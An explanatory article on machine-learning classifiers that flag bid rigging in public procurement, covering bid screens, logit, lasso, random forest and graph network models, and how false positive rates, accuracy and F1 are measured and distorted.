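# Error rates of machine-learning classifiers that flag collusion in public procurement

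## What is bid rigging, and what counts as an error in detecting it?

Bid rigging is a secret agreement among bidders about who will win a tender and at what price. It is the form collusion takes in public procurement, where governments buy goods, services and building works. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, has a formal recommendation on fighting bid rigging. The practice is illegal in every country that adheres to the recommendation, and a crime in many of them.

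Competition authorities, the public agencies that enforce the law against cartels, increasingly use machine-learning classifiers to search for rigged tenders. These models learn from labelled examples of known cartels and honest competition, then sort new cases into collusive and competitive. A classifier can flag innocent firms or miss a cartel. Both errors cost money, and the published figures for them are easy to misread.

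### How a cartel rigs a tender

Public buyers commonly award contracts by sealed bid. The buyer announces what it wants, such as the resurfacing of a road, and sets a deadline. Each interested firm works out its costs, adds a margin and submits a price that its rivals cannot see. The buyer then opens the bids and, if price is the only criterion, takes the lowest. Because no firm knows what its rivals will bid, one that pads its margin risks losing the contract, so every firm has a reason to bid close to cost.

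A cartel removes that risk. Suppose five firms could each resurface the road for about €1 million, and that competition would bring the winning price to €1.05 million. The five agree beforehand that one will take the job at €1.25 million. The other four submit cover bids, which are deliberately set too high to win, between €1.29 million and €1.35 million. The buyer receives five bids and has no obvious reason to complain, but by picking the lowest it pays an overcharge of €200,000.

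Cover bids don't always work through the price. The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) also count a bid with special terms that the firm knows the buyer will refuse. And there are ways to rig a tender without any cover bids:

- **Bid suppression.** Some firms stay away, or withdraw a bid they have already made, so that the chosen winner gets through. In a collective boycott nobody bids at all, in the hope that the buyer will change the specifications or hand the contract to one firm without a tender.
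- **Bid rotation.** The members keep bidding but take turns to win. They may share out contracts of roughly equal value, or in proportion to each firm's size.
- **Market allocation.** The members divide up customers, regions or types of contract, and each stays out of the others' territory or submits only cover bids there.

Cartels freely mix these forms of bid rigging. The differences matter for detection because a withheld bid, unlike a cover bid, leaves no price in the data. When only one firm bids, a statistic based on the spread of bids is uninformative.

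The cartel also has to compensate the members that agree to lose. The OECD mentions subcontracts from the designated winner, cash, and invoices for work that nobody did. Members also monitor each other, and where a buyer often issues similar tenders, they can punish a cheat by competing for the contracts that the cartel had reserved for it. A cartel is complete if it includes every bidder in a tender, and incomplete if at least one honest outsider also bids.

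Even an established cartel sometimes fails to collude. In *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, Harrington and Imhof (2022) describe 139 Japanese road-paving tenders in which the buyers set a minimum and a maximum bid. The winning price was between 91% and 95% of the maximum in 123 tenders and equal to the minimum in the other 16. No winning price fell in the wide gap between these two levels. Harrington and Imhof attribute the minimum-price wins to cartel members bidding aggressively when the cartel failed to agree or faced outside bidders.

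### Why authorities began to screen bids

Screening looks for gaps like the one in the Japanese data. A screen is a statistic computed from bids that tends to differ between rigged and competitive tenders, and a classifier usually takes several screens as its input. Until recently, agencies mostly relied on whistleblowers, complainants and firms that applied for leniency to catch cartels, according to *Rigged bids, real costs*, a publication of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

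Under a leniency program, a cartel member that confesses and hands over evidence escapes some or all of its punishment. The program works because each member worries that another will confess first. In many countries leniency has been the main source of cartel cases, and sometimes the only one, so a fall in leniency applications alarmed authorities. Across 48 jurisdictions with complete records, the OECD (2022) found 64% fewer applications in 2020 than in 2015. Applications fell by 71% in Europe and 69% in the Americas.

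That figure is out of date, though people still cite it as the standard argument for screening. It ends in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when restrictions kept inspectors out of firms' offices and guilty firms risked less by waiting. A later OECD review of the decade to 2024 found that applications rose by 12% in 2021, 23% in 2022 and 58% in 2023, then fell by 20% in 2024. Compounding the yearly changes puts 2024 about 37% below 2015. The series excludes the United States. The OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023, the most since 2016.

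Leniency has partly recovered, so the better argument for screening is that leniency depends on other methods of detection, not that it has collapsed. A firm confesses when it thinks somebody might catch it anyway. The European Commission seems to have drawn this conclusion. Freshfields' *European Commission says leniency returns*, a law firm's account of remarks by a Commission official, reports that half of the Commission's current cartel cases began on its own initiative and that the Commission intends to keep roughly that share, partly to push firms towards confessing.

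It is also unclear why applications fell. Fewer cartels may have formed, or the same number may have kept quiet, perhaps because a firm that confesses can face damages claims from its customers. Counting cases can't settle this because, as Harrington and Imhof point out, we can't tell from the cartels that authorities discover how many they miss. Not knowing how many they miss also makes it hard to measure how often a classifier is wrong.

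### Four outcomes and five measures

A classifier gives each case a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flags the case if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Each case is either rigged or competitive, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below shows invented counts of each outcome for 1,000 tenders, of which 100 are rigged.

| | Rigged tender | Competitive tender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
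| **Flag** | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| **No flag** | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures of error are fractions of these counts. They differ mainly in what goes on the bottom of the fraction.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | share of competitive tenders that the classifier flags | 90 / 900 = 10% |
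| False negative rate | share of rigged tenders that it fails to flag | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Precision | share of flags that fall on rigged tenders | 80 / 170 = 47% |
| Share of wrong flags | share of flags that fall on competitive tenders | 90 / 170 = 53% |
| Accuracy | share of all tenders that it classifies correctly | 890 / 1,000 = 89% |

Some studies instead report sensitivity, or recall, which is 100% minus the false negative rate (80% here), and specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate (90% here). Statisticians call the share of flags that are wrong the false discovery rate, which is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. Economists who study cartels often call accuracy the "correct classification rate".

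The false positive rate of 10% is the share of the 90 competitive tenders that were flagged, which is the risk an honest bidder faces. An investigator looking at a flagged tender needs the 53%, the share of flags that are wrong. These figures are easy to confuse, and someone who hears "a 10% false positive rate" may conclude that nine flags in ten are right, when fewer than half are in this example. The gap between the two figures widens as the prevalence of bid rigging, the share of all screened tenders that are rigged, goes down.

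Accuracy can also be misleading when most tenders are competitive. A program that never flagged anything would be right about all 900 competitive tenders and wrong about the 100 rigged ones. Its accuracy would be 90%, one percentage point higher than that of the classifier in the table, even though it would detect no rigged tenders.

### Bids, tenders, firms and markets

The example uses counts of tenders, but a classifier can also label single bids, groups of firms or entire markets, and an error means something different in each case.

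If a classifier that judges tenders flags one of the 16 Japanese paving tenders in which the cartel broke down, the flag is a false positive, because the firms competed for that contract. If the classifier judges firms instead, suspecting the same bidders is correct. When an incomplete cartel rigs a tender in which three members and two outsiders bid, a flag on the tender counts as a true positive, but it also puts two honest firms under suspicion.

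False positives also accumulate for firms that bid often. With a false positive rate of 10% per tender, an honest firm that bids in 20 competitive tenders a year should expect two flags. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be 88%. They probably aren't, because a firm with unusual but innocent bidding habits would be flagged repeatedly while others were never flagged. Repeated flags are worse for that firm and harder for an investigator to recognize as errors.

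A flag on a single bid is the most specific, since it names one firm on one occasion, but it rests on the least evidence. According to the OECD's guidelines, a high bid may simply reflect a different estimate of the job's cost, and a firm may stay out of a tender because it is too busy. A flag on a group of firms draws on all the tenders in which they met, so one odd bid matters less, but a wrong flag casts doubt on years of honest bidding by several companies.

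Market-level flags are the mildest because they don't single out any firm, but this also limits their use. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, argue that an authority needs suspicion against identifiable firms to justify a dawn raid (an unannounced inspection of a firm's premises), and that market-wide tests rarely provide it. Imhof works at the Swiss Competition Commission, so this view comes from inside an authority. Even in a correctly flagged market, most tenders may be free of collusion, because some cartels operate only in one region or on one type of contract.

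For these reasons, a 10% false positive rate for tenders is not comparable to a 10% rate for markets, and a study's error rates are hard to interpret without knowing which unit was counted.

### Three events that share the name "false positive"

People who worry about false positives in cartel detection often have different events in mind. Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues (2023), in *The value of screening tools in cartel cases*, a report for the Norwegian competition authority, call false positives one of the main problems of screening, and they mean red flags where there is no cartel. According to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), the officials who discussed screening at an OECD meeting in 2013 feared wasting time and resources on a case in which no illegal activity had occurred. A defence lawyer would more likely think of a wrongful finding of guilt.

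A wrong flag occurs whenever the classifier's score for a competitive case reaches the threshold, even if the flag has no consequences. Suppose the authority in the example can investigate only 17 of its 170 flags and picks them at random. About nine of the 17 will be wrong, and the other 81 or so wrong flags will not be investigated.

An investigation that finds nothing doesn't prove that the flag was wrong. Suppose investigators find proof in five of the eight rigged tenders but not in the other three, because the cartel kept no record of its messages. They then close 12 of the 17 cases without proof, of which nine began with a wrong flag and three with a correct one. An authority that counted every empty investigation as a classifier error would put its share of wrong flags at 71% instead of 53%.

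Firms sometimes align their prices by watching each other's, without making an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the OECD notes that it is legal in most jurisdictions. Flagging it is an error under the definition of bid rigging used here, because there is no secret agreement to find. But such a flag differs from one on random noise, because the classifier may have detected a real departure from competition.

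A false flag leads to a wrongful finding of guilt only if an authority or a court examines the evidence and concludes that an honest firm colluded. Harrington and Imhof describe screening as a cheap way to choose where to investigate, not meant to deliver conclusive evidence. Their example is the South African cement cartel, where screening helped to justify a dawn raid, the raid prompted members to apply for leniency, and convictions followed. The OECD likewise says that screens are seldom sufficient proof by themselves. The rate of wrongful findings therefore depends on what investigators and judges do after the flag, and a false positive rate of 10% does not mean that one honest firm in ten is fined. Testing a classifier on old bids cannot measure the rate of wrongful findings.

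## How does a classifier turn bids into a suspicion score?

A classifier starts from the few prices bid in a tender. In Switzerland, where much of the research comes from, the public buyer records each bidder and price when it opens the bids. An analyst uses that record to compute a handful of statistics called screens, and an algorithm combines them into a suspicion score. The algorithm learns from known cases which values of the screens are suspicious, so nobody has to decide this in advance.

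The basic method needs only bid prices, so an authority can screen a market without asking firms for data and alerting them. Older econometric tests also need data on costs, such as each firm's distance from the building site, and check whether bids follow costs as they would under competition. A well-run cartel can pass these tests. Road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged virtually every contract between January 1999 and March 2005, and their written agreement favoured firms near the site with little work in hand. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, found that the rigged bids followed costs so closely that the standard tests often missed the collusion. Screens ignore costs and measure only how the bids in a tender compare with each other.

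### Three screens and why rigging moves them

In a tender with n bids, b₁ is the lowest bid, b₂ the second lowest, b̄ the average and s the standard deviation, which measures how far bids typically lie from their average.

| Screen | Formula | Expected effect of rigging |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | s / b̄ | falls |
| Normalized distance | (b₂ − b₁) / average gap between neighbouring bids | rises |
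| Skewness | n / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) × Σ((bᵢ − b̄) / s)³ | becomes negative |

The coefficient of variation expresses the spread of the bids as a percentage of their average, so it doesn't depend on the size of the contract. The normalized distance is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the average gap between neighbouring bids. Skewness measures how lopsided the bids are. It is negative when one bid lies far below the rest and positive when one lies far above.

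The Ticino cartel's procedure shows why the spread of bids should shrink. Firms calculated their own bids before the weekly meeting. Once the members had chosen a winner and a price, any firm with a lower bid had to raise it above that price. According to Imhof and colleagues (2026), firms also had to be able to justify their cover bids from the tender documents, which presumably ruled out absurdly high prices. Bids that would have been low therefore end up just above the winner's, and the coefficient of variation falls.

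The other two screens, normalized distance and skewness, respond to the gap that a cartel leaves between the winning bid and the cover bids. Swiss buyers also consider quality and references, so a cover bid only slightly above the designated winner's might win by accident. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) reports that members of another Swiss road-building cartel, in the See-Gaster region, generally kept their cover bids at least 2–3% above the winner's. This leaves one low bid with a cluster above it, which raises the normalized distance and makes skewness negative. Imhof's *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging* (2017) links this pattern to cartels without side payments. Their members receive their share of the gains as contracts, so it is very important that the designated firm wins.

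The gap between the two lowest bids can signal collusion without being unusually wide. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, studied 584 Swiss tenders, 299 from the active periods of four construction cartels and 285 from afterwards. The median gap was similar in both, at 3.96% in cartel periods and 3.52% in competitive ones. But the losing bids were closer together in cartel periods, so the gap was larger relative to the gaps between them. The normalized distance is therefore informative where the plain percentage gap is not.

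Screens also need a minimum number of bids. Skewness requires three, and Huber and Imhof kept only tenders with at least four because kurtosis, another of their screens, requires four. (Kurtosis measures how far a distribution combines a tight cluster with a few extreme values.) A tender with one or two bids gets no score. If a cartel keeps rivals from bidding, its tenders may drop out of the data and so not count as false negatives in a published error rate.

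### Two tenders worked by hand

Suppose four firms bid 100, 105, 106 and 107 thousand francs in tender A, and 100, 103, 112 and 121 thousand in tender B. The lowest bid is the same. For tender A, the calculation goes as follows:

- **Coefficient of variation.** The average is 104.5, and the bids differ from it by −4.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The squares of these differences add up to 29. Dividing by n − 1, which is 3, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 3.11. That is 3.0% of the average.
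- **Normalized distance.** The gaps between neighbouring bids are 5, 1 and 1, with an average of 2.33. The gap between the two lowest bids is 5, so the normalized distance is 5 / 2.33, or 2.1.
- **Skewness.** The cubes of the four differences add up to −72. Dividing by the cube of the standard deviation (30.1) and multiplying by 4/6 gives −1.6.

The same steps for tender B give a standard deviation of 9.49 and an average of 109, so the coefficient of variation is 8.7%. The lowest gap is 3 and the average gap is 7, so the normalized distance is 0.4. Skewness is 0.6.

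The next table sets these values beside the Swiss averages from Huber and Imhof, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Screen | Tender A | Swiss cartel periods | Tender B | Swiss competitive periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 3.0% | 3.42% (0.69 to 13.74) | 8.7% | 8.05% (1.49 to 34.14) |
| Normalized distance | 2.1 | 2.23 (0.19 to 6.95) | 0.4 | 1.01 (0.01 to 3.77) |
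| Skewness | −1.6 | −0.58 (−2.76 to 2.21) | 0.6 | 0.27 (−1.83 to 2.36) |

Tender A looks like a typical rigged tender and tender B like a typical competitive one, but the ranges in brackets overlap almost completely. At least one competitive tender had a coefficient of variation of 1.49%, half that of tender A, and at least one rigged tender had 13.74%, far above the competitive average. The standard deviation of the coefficient of variation was 1.73 percentage points in cartel periods and 4.48 in competitive ones, so values far from the average were common, especially among competitive tenders.

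No single cut-off can separate competitive tenders from rigged ones when the two groups overlap. In a large Swiss market covered by Imhof and colleagues' 2025 study of 13 markets, half of the competitive tenders had a coefficient of variation below 6.5%, while a quarter of the rigged ones were above 6.9%. An authority that flagged every tender below 6.5% would flag half of the competitive tenders and still miss at least a quarter of the rigged ones.

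Some cartels barely affect the screens. Imhof and colleagues found no clear difference between rigged and competitive tenders for school milk in Ohio. Most of the tenders they could use had only three bids, and cartel members may have chosen not to bid instead of submitting cover bids.

Collusion changes the bids, and the classifier infers collusion from the bids, as Huber and Imhof point out. Anything that pulls honest bids closer together also raises the score, so the scores of honest and collusive tenders overlap.

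### Combining screens into a score

Using several screens at once reduces the overlap, because a tender that looks ordinary on one may stand out on another. The simplest way to combine them is logit regression. It gives each screen a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum z into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

One of Huber and Imhof's models uses only two screens, the normalized distance (ND) and the coefficient of variation in percent (CV). Fitted to all 584 tenders, it is:

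z = 1.74 + 0.89 × ND − 0.61 × CV

As expected, a wide gap between the lowest bids raises the score, and a wide spread across the bids lowers it. Tender A has a z of 1.83 and a score of 0.86, while tender B has a z of −3.19 and a score of 0.04. At Huber and Imhof's default threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags tender A and clears tender B. The scores are estimated probabilities, but 51% of the tenders used to fit the formula were rigged, so a score of 0.86 does not mean an 86% chance of collusion in a market where rigging is rarer.

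The formula can easily misclassify tenders that are not at all extreme. An honest tender with the average normalized distance for competitive periods (1.01) but a coefficient of variation one standard deviation below average (3.57%) scores 0.61, a false positive. A rigged tender scores 0.36 and goes unnoticed if its coefficient of variation (5.15%) and normalized distance (0.92) are both one standard deviation off in the direction that suggests competition.

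**Lasso logit regression** handles many more predictors. Huber and Imhof began with ten: eight screens, the number of bids and the average bid, which stands in for the value of the contract. Adding the square of each and the product of every pair brought the total to 65. With so many, ordinary logit regression tends to fit accidents in the training data. The lasso counters this with a penalty. It chooses the weights that maximize

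(fit to the known cases) − λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

where the fit is the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the true labels. Each weight now has a cost, so the lasso shrinks the less useful ones, many of them to exactly zero. The constant λ sets how strict the penalty is. To choose it, Huber and Imhof divided the training data into 15 parts, fitted the model on 14 of them for each candidate value of λ and checked its predictions on the one left out. They rotated through all 15 parts and kept the value with the smallest average error.

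The normalized distance and the coefficient of variation got by far the largest weights. Yet when Huber and Imhof removed both, accuracy hardly fell, because the remaining screens carry much of the same information. A screen can therefore have a small weight and still be informative. Skewness, for example, clearly differs between cartel and competitive periods, but it adds little once the two stronger screens are in the model.

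**Random forests** replace the weighted sum with many decision trees. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the screens. Wallimann and colleagues describe an earlier Swiss rule that amounts to a small tree built by hand. The rule classes a tender as suspicious if the coefficient of variation is below 6% and the gap between the two lowest bids is larger than the standard deviation of the losing bids. Tender A meets both conditions, with a coefficient of variation of 3.0% and a gap of 5 against a standard deviation of 1, while Tender B meets neither.

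A decision tree learns its questions from the data. The algorithm tries many cut-offs on the screens and keeps the one that best separates rigged from competitive tenders. It then repeats this within each of the two groups until the groups are small or it reaches a set limit. A new tender gets the majority label of the group it falls into. A tree can learn combinations of screens, for example that a narrow spread is suspicious only alongside a wide gap between the two lowest bids, whereas an analyst using the lasso has to add such combinations as extra predictors.

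A single tree with many branches is unreliable, because a few odd tenders in the training data can change its splits. A random forest therefore grows many trees, each on a different random sample of the training tenders. At every split, the algorithm can choose only from a random subset of the screens, which keeps the trees from all making the same mistakes. Wallimann and colleagues grew 1,000 trees and classified tenders by majority vote. The share of trees that classify a tender as collusive can serve as its score, so if 700 of 1,000 trees do, the score is 0.7.

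**Ensembles** average the scores of several algorithms. Huber and Imhof's ensemble combines a random forest, bagged trees and a neural network. Bagged trees are like a random forest, except that every split may use any screen. The neural network passes weighted sums of the screens through a layer of curved functions. Each algorithm's weight in the ensemble depends on how well it predicts held-out parts of the training data. If the three had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and gave a tender scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the ensemble's score would be 0.78.

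Averaging algorithms can offset their individual weaknesses, but all of these methods give a rigged tender and an honest one the same score if their screens are identical. Later work has therefore focused on the algorithms' inputs.

### When honest outsiders also bid

A single honest bid can hide a cartel from the classifier. Suppose the four firms in tender A are a cartel and an outsider bids 121. The cartel still wins at 100, but the coefficient of variation rises from 3.0% to 7.3%, the normalized distance falls from 2.1 to about 1, and the two-screen formula's score drops from 0.86 to 0.14. The tender becomes a false negative, even though the cartel's own bids haven't changed.

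Wallimann and colleagues reduce this error by computing the screens for every subgroup of three or four bids. The five bids in the example form five subgroups of four. One of them contains exactly the cartel's bids, so the lowest coefficient of variation among the subgroups is again 3.0% and the highest normalized distance is again 2.1. The method doesn't require knowing which firms are in the cartel, because it uses the average, median, minimum and maximum of each screen over all the subgroups. These statistics and the ordinary screens for the whole tender give a random forest 77 predictors.

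In the Swiss data, the minimum coefficient of variation across subgroups of bids seems to distinguish incomplete cartels from competition better than the coefficient for the whole tender. In one sample of tenders with incomplete cartels, the whole-tender coefficient averaged 7.79%, about three quarters of the 10.12% in competitive tenders. The minimum across subgroups of four bids averaged 3.16%, about half of the 6.24% in competitive tenders.

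The figure for competitive tenders also fell, because in a long list of honest bids some are bound to be close together. Six bids form 15 subgroups of four, and ten bids form 210. An algorithm that relied on the minimum alone would therefore risk flagging honest tenders because they had many bidders, so it is worth including the other summaries. The method also needs at least three cartel bids in the tender, because if only two members bid, every subgroup includes an outsider.

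### Judging groups of firms instead of tenders

To reduce false positives, Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, classify groups of three firms, which they call coalitions, in four steps:

1. Pick three firms and find all the tenders in which all three bid. The method requires at least three such tenders.
2. Discard everyone else's bids.
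3. Compute the screens in each tender from the three remaining bids.
4. Take the average, median, minimum and maximum of each screen over the tenders, and give these to the algorithm.

The most informative predictors included the median coefficient of variation, which in Switzerland averaged 3.38% for groups of cartel members and 6.80% for competitive groups. A few odd tenders have little effect on a median. Three honest firms that had bid against each other in 21 tenders, about the average for competitive groups in the Swiss data, would need unusually close bids in 11 of them to get an unusually low median. But bidding together often does not protect honest firms from a low median if they have a lasting innocent reason to bid alike.

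Discarding the other firms' bids also removes the distortion from outsiders, but it often removes the winner as well. If five cartel members bid, they form ten groups of three, four of which lack the designated winner. Without the winner, tender A's bids are 105, 106 and 107. The coefficient of variation falls further, to 0.9%, but the normalized distance is exactly 1, as in any evenly spaced set of bids. When Imhof and Wallimann kept only the screens for asymmetry, such as the normalized distance and skewness, accuracy fell by roughly 20 percentage points.

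Groups of four would contain the winner more often, but they couldn't isolate a cartel of three. There are also many more of them, since 75 firms can form 67,525 groups of three and more than 1.2 million groups of four. For large datasets, Imhof and Wallimann suggest classifying tenders first and then checking the firms that bid in the suspicious ones.

The method was trained and tested only on groups made up entirely of colluding firms or entirely of competing ones. A new market with an incomplete cartel would also contain mixed groups, such as two cartel members and one outsider. Neither label fits such a group, and flagging it would implicate an honest firm.

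### Linking tenders that share bidders

Graph attention networks still score each tender, but they let similar tenders influence each other's scores. In the version by Imhof and colleagues (2025), each point in the graph is a tender with its screens, and links connect tenders with largely the same bidders. The aim is to reduce the effect of exceptions. If a cartel's bids look competitive in one tender, the cartel's other tenders can still raise that tender's score. Similarly, an honest tender that looks suspicious should get a lower score if the tenders linked to it look ordinary.

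The strength of a link depends on two quantities. The Jaccard similarity measures how far the bidders in tenders i and j overlap:

J = (number of firms that bid in both tenders) / (number of firms that bid in at least one)

If firms 1, 2, 3 and 4 bid in one tender and firms 1, 2, 3 and 5 in another, they have three bidders in common out of five, so J is 0.6. The time weight reduces the influence of tenders that took place long before or after:

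δ = e^(−(tᵢ − tⱼ)² / λ)

Here tᵢ and tⱼ are the dates of the tenders, and λ (unrelated to the lasso's penalty) sets how quickly the influence fades. The network learns λ from the training data. δ is 1 for two tenders on the same date and approaches 0 as the gap between their dates grows.

Multiplying the two gives the link a raw strength of J × δ. The network then raises e to the power of each raw strength and divides each result by the total over all linked tenders, including the tender itself, so the weights add to 1. In most graph attention networks, the algorithm learns these weights from the features of the linked points. Imhof and colleagues fixed them by formula, apart from λ, because they had a good idea of which tenders belong together.

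To score tenders, the network converts each tender's screens into 64 learned features, replaces them with a weighted average of the linked tenders' features, and sets any negative results to zero. It does this twice, so each tender's result can reflect tenders up to two links away. A final layer then uses that result to classify the tender.

A tender's own bids can have little influence. Its raw strength with itself is 1. If it also has nine linked tenders, each with a similarity of 0.6 and a time weight of 0.9, each of those links has a raw strength of 0.54. The tender's own weight in the first round of averaging is then only 15%, and the linked tenders supply the other 85%.

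Using neighbouring tenders to score a tender helps only when they are of the same kind, rigged or competitive, and can otherwise mislead the classifier. In one small Swiss market, all 17 firms belonged to the cartel and went on bidding against each other after it ended. The network wrongly flagged 18 of the 38 competitive tenders there, compared with 13 for an ensemble that looked at each tender separately. Imhof and colleagues think that rigged tenders from the cartel's last months influenced the scores of the honest ones that followed. If they are right, this method is especially likely to wrongly flag firms that stop colluding but keep bidding in the same tenders.

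## How are error rates measured, and what can distort them?

Researchers measure error rates by running a classifier on old tenders and comparing its flags with what investigators or courts established. This is how they found the 18 wrong flags among 38 competitive tenders in that small Swiss market. The measured rates depend on which tenders the researchers kept for testing, how many of those were rigged, and whether they were correctly labeled as rigged or competitive.

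### Training and test samples

Researchers fit the classifier on a training sample and count its errors on a separate test sample, because a flexible algorithm can memorize the cases it learns from. For example, a decision tree with enough branches can put every training tender in its own group and label each one correctly, yet do badly on new tenders.

Huber and Imhof randomly assigned 75% of their 584 Swiss tenders to training and the other 146 to testing. They set the lasso's penalty by cross-validation within the training sample, so the test tenders had no influence on it. A test sample of this size holds about 71 competitive tenders, and each one that is classified differently moves the false positive rate by 1.4 percentage points. To make the results depend less on which tenders were drawn for testing, Huber and Imhof repeated the random split 100 times and averaged the results.

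However, all 100 test samples come from the same four cartels, so a stable average is little evidence of how well the classifier would perform on a fifth cartel.

An error rate measured on very few cases is very imprecise. *Идентификация картелей на электронных аукционах госзакупок* (Ефимов, 2024), a Russian study of electronic auctions, compared 89,000 auctions with the texts of more than 1,100 cartel cases and found only 20 auctions with a proven cartel. The study added 20 random auctions as honest examples and kept 30% of the 40, or 12 auctions, for testing. The reported accuracy of 91% is consistent with 11 correct answers out of 12. The classifier flagged no honest auctions, but the test sample seems to have contained only five. A classifier with a false positive rate of 45% would clear all five about one time in 20.

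### When test cases resemble training cases

Random splits work well when cases are independent, but tenders rigged by the same cartel are not. The same firms meet under the same rules and space their cover bids in similar ways. The Ticino cartel accounts for 148 of the 299 rigged tenders in Huber and Imhof's data. A random split puts about 111 of these in the training sample and 37 in the test sample. The test then partly measures how well the classifier recognizes more tenders from a cartel it was trained on, whereas an authority wants to find unknown cartels.

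Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the classifier during training. It is especially hard to avoid when each case is a group of firms. The See-Gaster cartel had eight firms, which can form 56 groups of three, and each group shares two members with 15 others. Imhof and Wallimann split such groups at random, using 75% for training. Most test groups from a cartel would therefore share two members, and many of the same bids, with several training groups.

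In *Collusion Detection with Graph Neural Networks*, Gomes, Kueck and colleagues (2024) classified individual bids. As precautions, they kept all of a company's bids in either the training set or the test set, and they left out the date. Bid rigging occurred only in the early years of their Japanese data, so a classifier given the date could have used it, instead of bidding patterns, to identify collusion.

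Splitting the data by company can still leak information from the training sample into the test sample. Eight of the ten features that Gomes and colleagues used, such as the coefficient of variation and the number of bids, have the same value for every bid in a tender. If one firm's bid is in the training sample and a rival's bid in the same tender is in the test sample, the classifier has already trained on a bid with the same values for those eight features. This may help explain why their graph network performed almost perfectly in Ticino, where every bidder colluded. Gomes and colleagues mention possible overfitting there.

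The remedy is to test the classifier on a cartel that was left out of training. When Huber and Imhof trained on three cartels and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four, their ensemble's accuracy was 85%, about the same as with random splits. But accuracy alone doesn't show how the errors changed. The false negative rate fell from 17% to 3%, while the false positive rate rose from 15% to 25%. Huber and Imhof attribute this to the unequal mix of rigged and competitive tenders in the four cartels' data.

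Accuracy can fall further with more varied data. *Public procurement cartels* (2026) reports 97% accuracy for a random forest trained and tested on a single cartel case, and 70–84% across many cartels and countries. Leakage probably explains only part of the gap, since learning many kinds of cartel at once is also harder.

Holding out a market is a weaker test if similar markets stay in the training data. Imhof and colleagues (2025) trained their graph attention network on seven markets and tested it on an eighth, rotating through all eight. They scaled the screens using only the training markets. But four of the eight markets are size classes of construction contracts in Okinawa, and some firms qualified for more than one. When one of these four was the test market, the other three were still in the training data. Holding out all the Japanese markets together would avoid this.

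Leakage can also come from the choice of settings. Imhof and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate (how fast the network adjusts) and dropout rate (the share of its units that training switches off at random). They compared the combinations by average accuracy on the held-out markets, which ranged from 79% to 91%, and reported the best as their main result. The average over the first 15 learning rates they tried was 85%. An authority screening a new market has no labels to show which setting happens to work best there, so 85% is a more realistic expectation than 91%, even if the new market resembles the old ones.

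### Unequal classes

Accuracy also depends on how common collusion is in the test data, which varies widely between the public datasets. The next table uses the shares of collusive bids that Gomes and colleagues report for six of them, and shows how two useless classifiers would score, one that labels every bid "competitive" and one that labels every bid "collusive". F1, explained below, runs from 0 to 1.

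| Dataset | Collusive bids | Accuracy of always "competitive" | F1 of always "collusive" | F1 of the graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8% | 92% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| United States | 12% | 88% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Brazil | 19% | 81% | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Italy | 40% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| St. Gallen and Graubünden | 59% | 41% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Ticino | 82% | 18% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

An accuracy of 90% would be impressive on the Italian data, but on the Japanese data it would be lower than the accuracy of never flagging anything. A classifier with low accuracy can still have learned something. The ordinary neural network that Gomes and colleagues trained on the Japanese data found 79% of the collusive bids and wrongly flagged about 19% of the competitive ones, so its accuracy was about 81%, 11 percentage points below that of never flagging anything.

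**Balanced accuracy** corrects for this by giving both classes the same weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of collusive cases flagged + share of competitive cases not flagged) / 2

On this measure, a classifier that gives every case the same answer scores 50%, however common collusion is in the data. The Japanese neural network scores 80%. But the measure doesn't reflect precision, the share of flagged cases that are actually collusive, which was only 27% for that network.

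**F1** combines precision with recall, the share of collusive cases that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score averages precision and recall but stays close to the lower of the two. For the Japanese network, a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 0.79 give an F1 of 0.40. F1 doesn't count competitive cases that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged, so a model can't raise it by clearing thousands of easy honest bids. However, F1 rises with the share of collusive cases, as the table shows, so a score of 0.62 is good in Japan but poor in eastern Switzerland. In Italy the graph network only matched a program that flags everything, and in St. Gallen and Graubünden it did worse than such a program.

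Precision alone can also mislead. When Gomes and colleagues applied their Japanese models to Brazil, precision was 1.00 and recall was 0.00. The models had flagged almost nothing, so they produced no false positives.

All these measures depend on a threshold, and curves show how they change as it moves. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random collusive case scores higher than a random competitive one, so guessing gives 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and guessing gives an area about equal to the share of collusive cases, which is 0.08 in the Japanese data. In the best run on that data, the neural network had an area of 0.93 under the ROC curve but only 0.56 under the precision-recall curve, while the graph network had 0.98 and 0.94. The two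 models have similar ROC areas, but an investigator working through the flags would find the graph network far more useful.

Some researchers balance the collusive and competitive classes before training. Gomes and colleagues kept all the data but made errors on the rarer class count for more, so that one collusive bid in Japan carried as much weight as 11 competitive ones. This stops the algorithm from ignoring collusion, but it also produces more false positives and inflates the suspicion scores.

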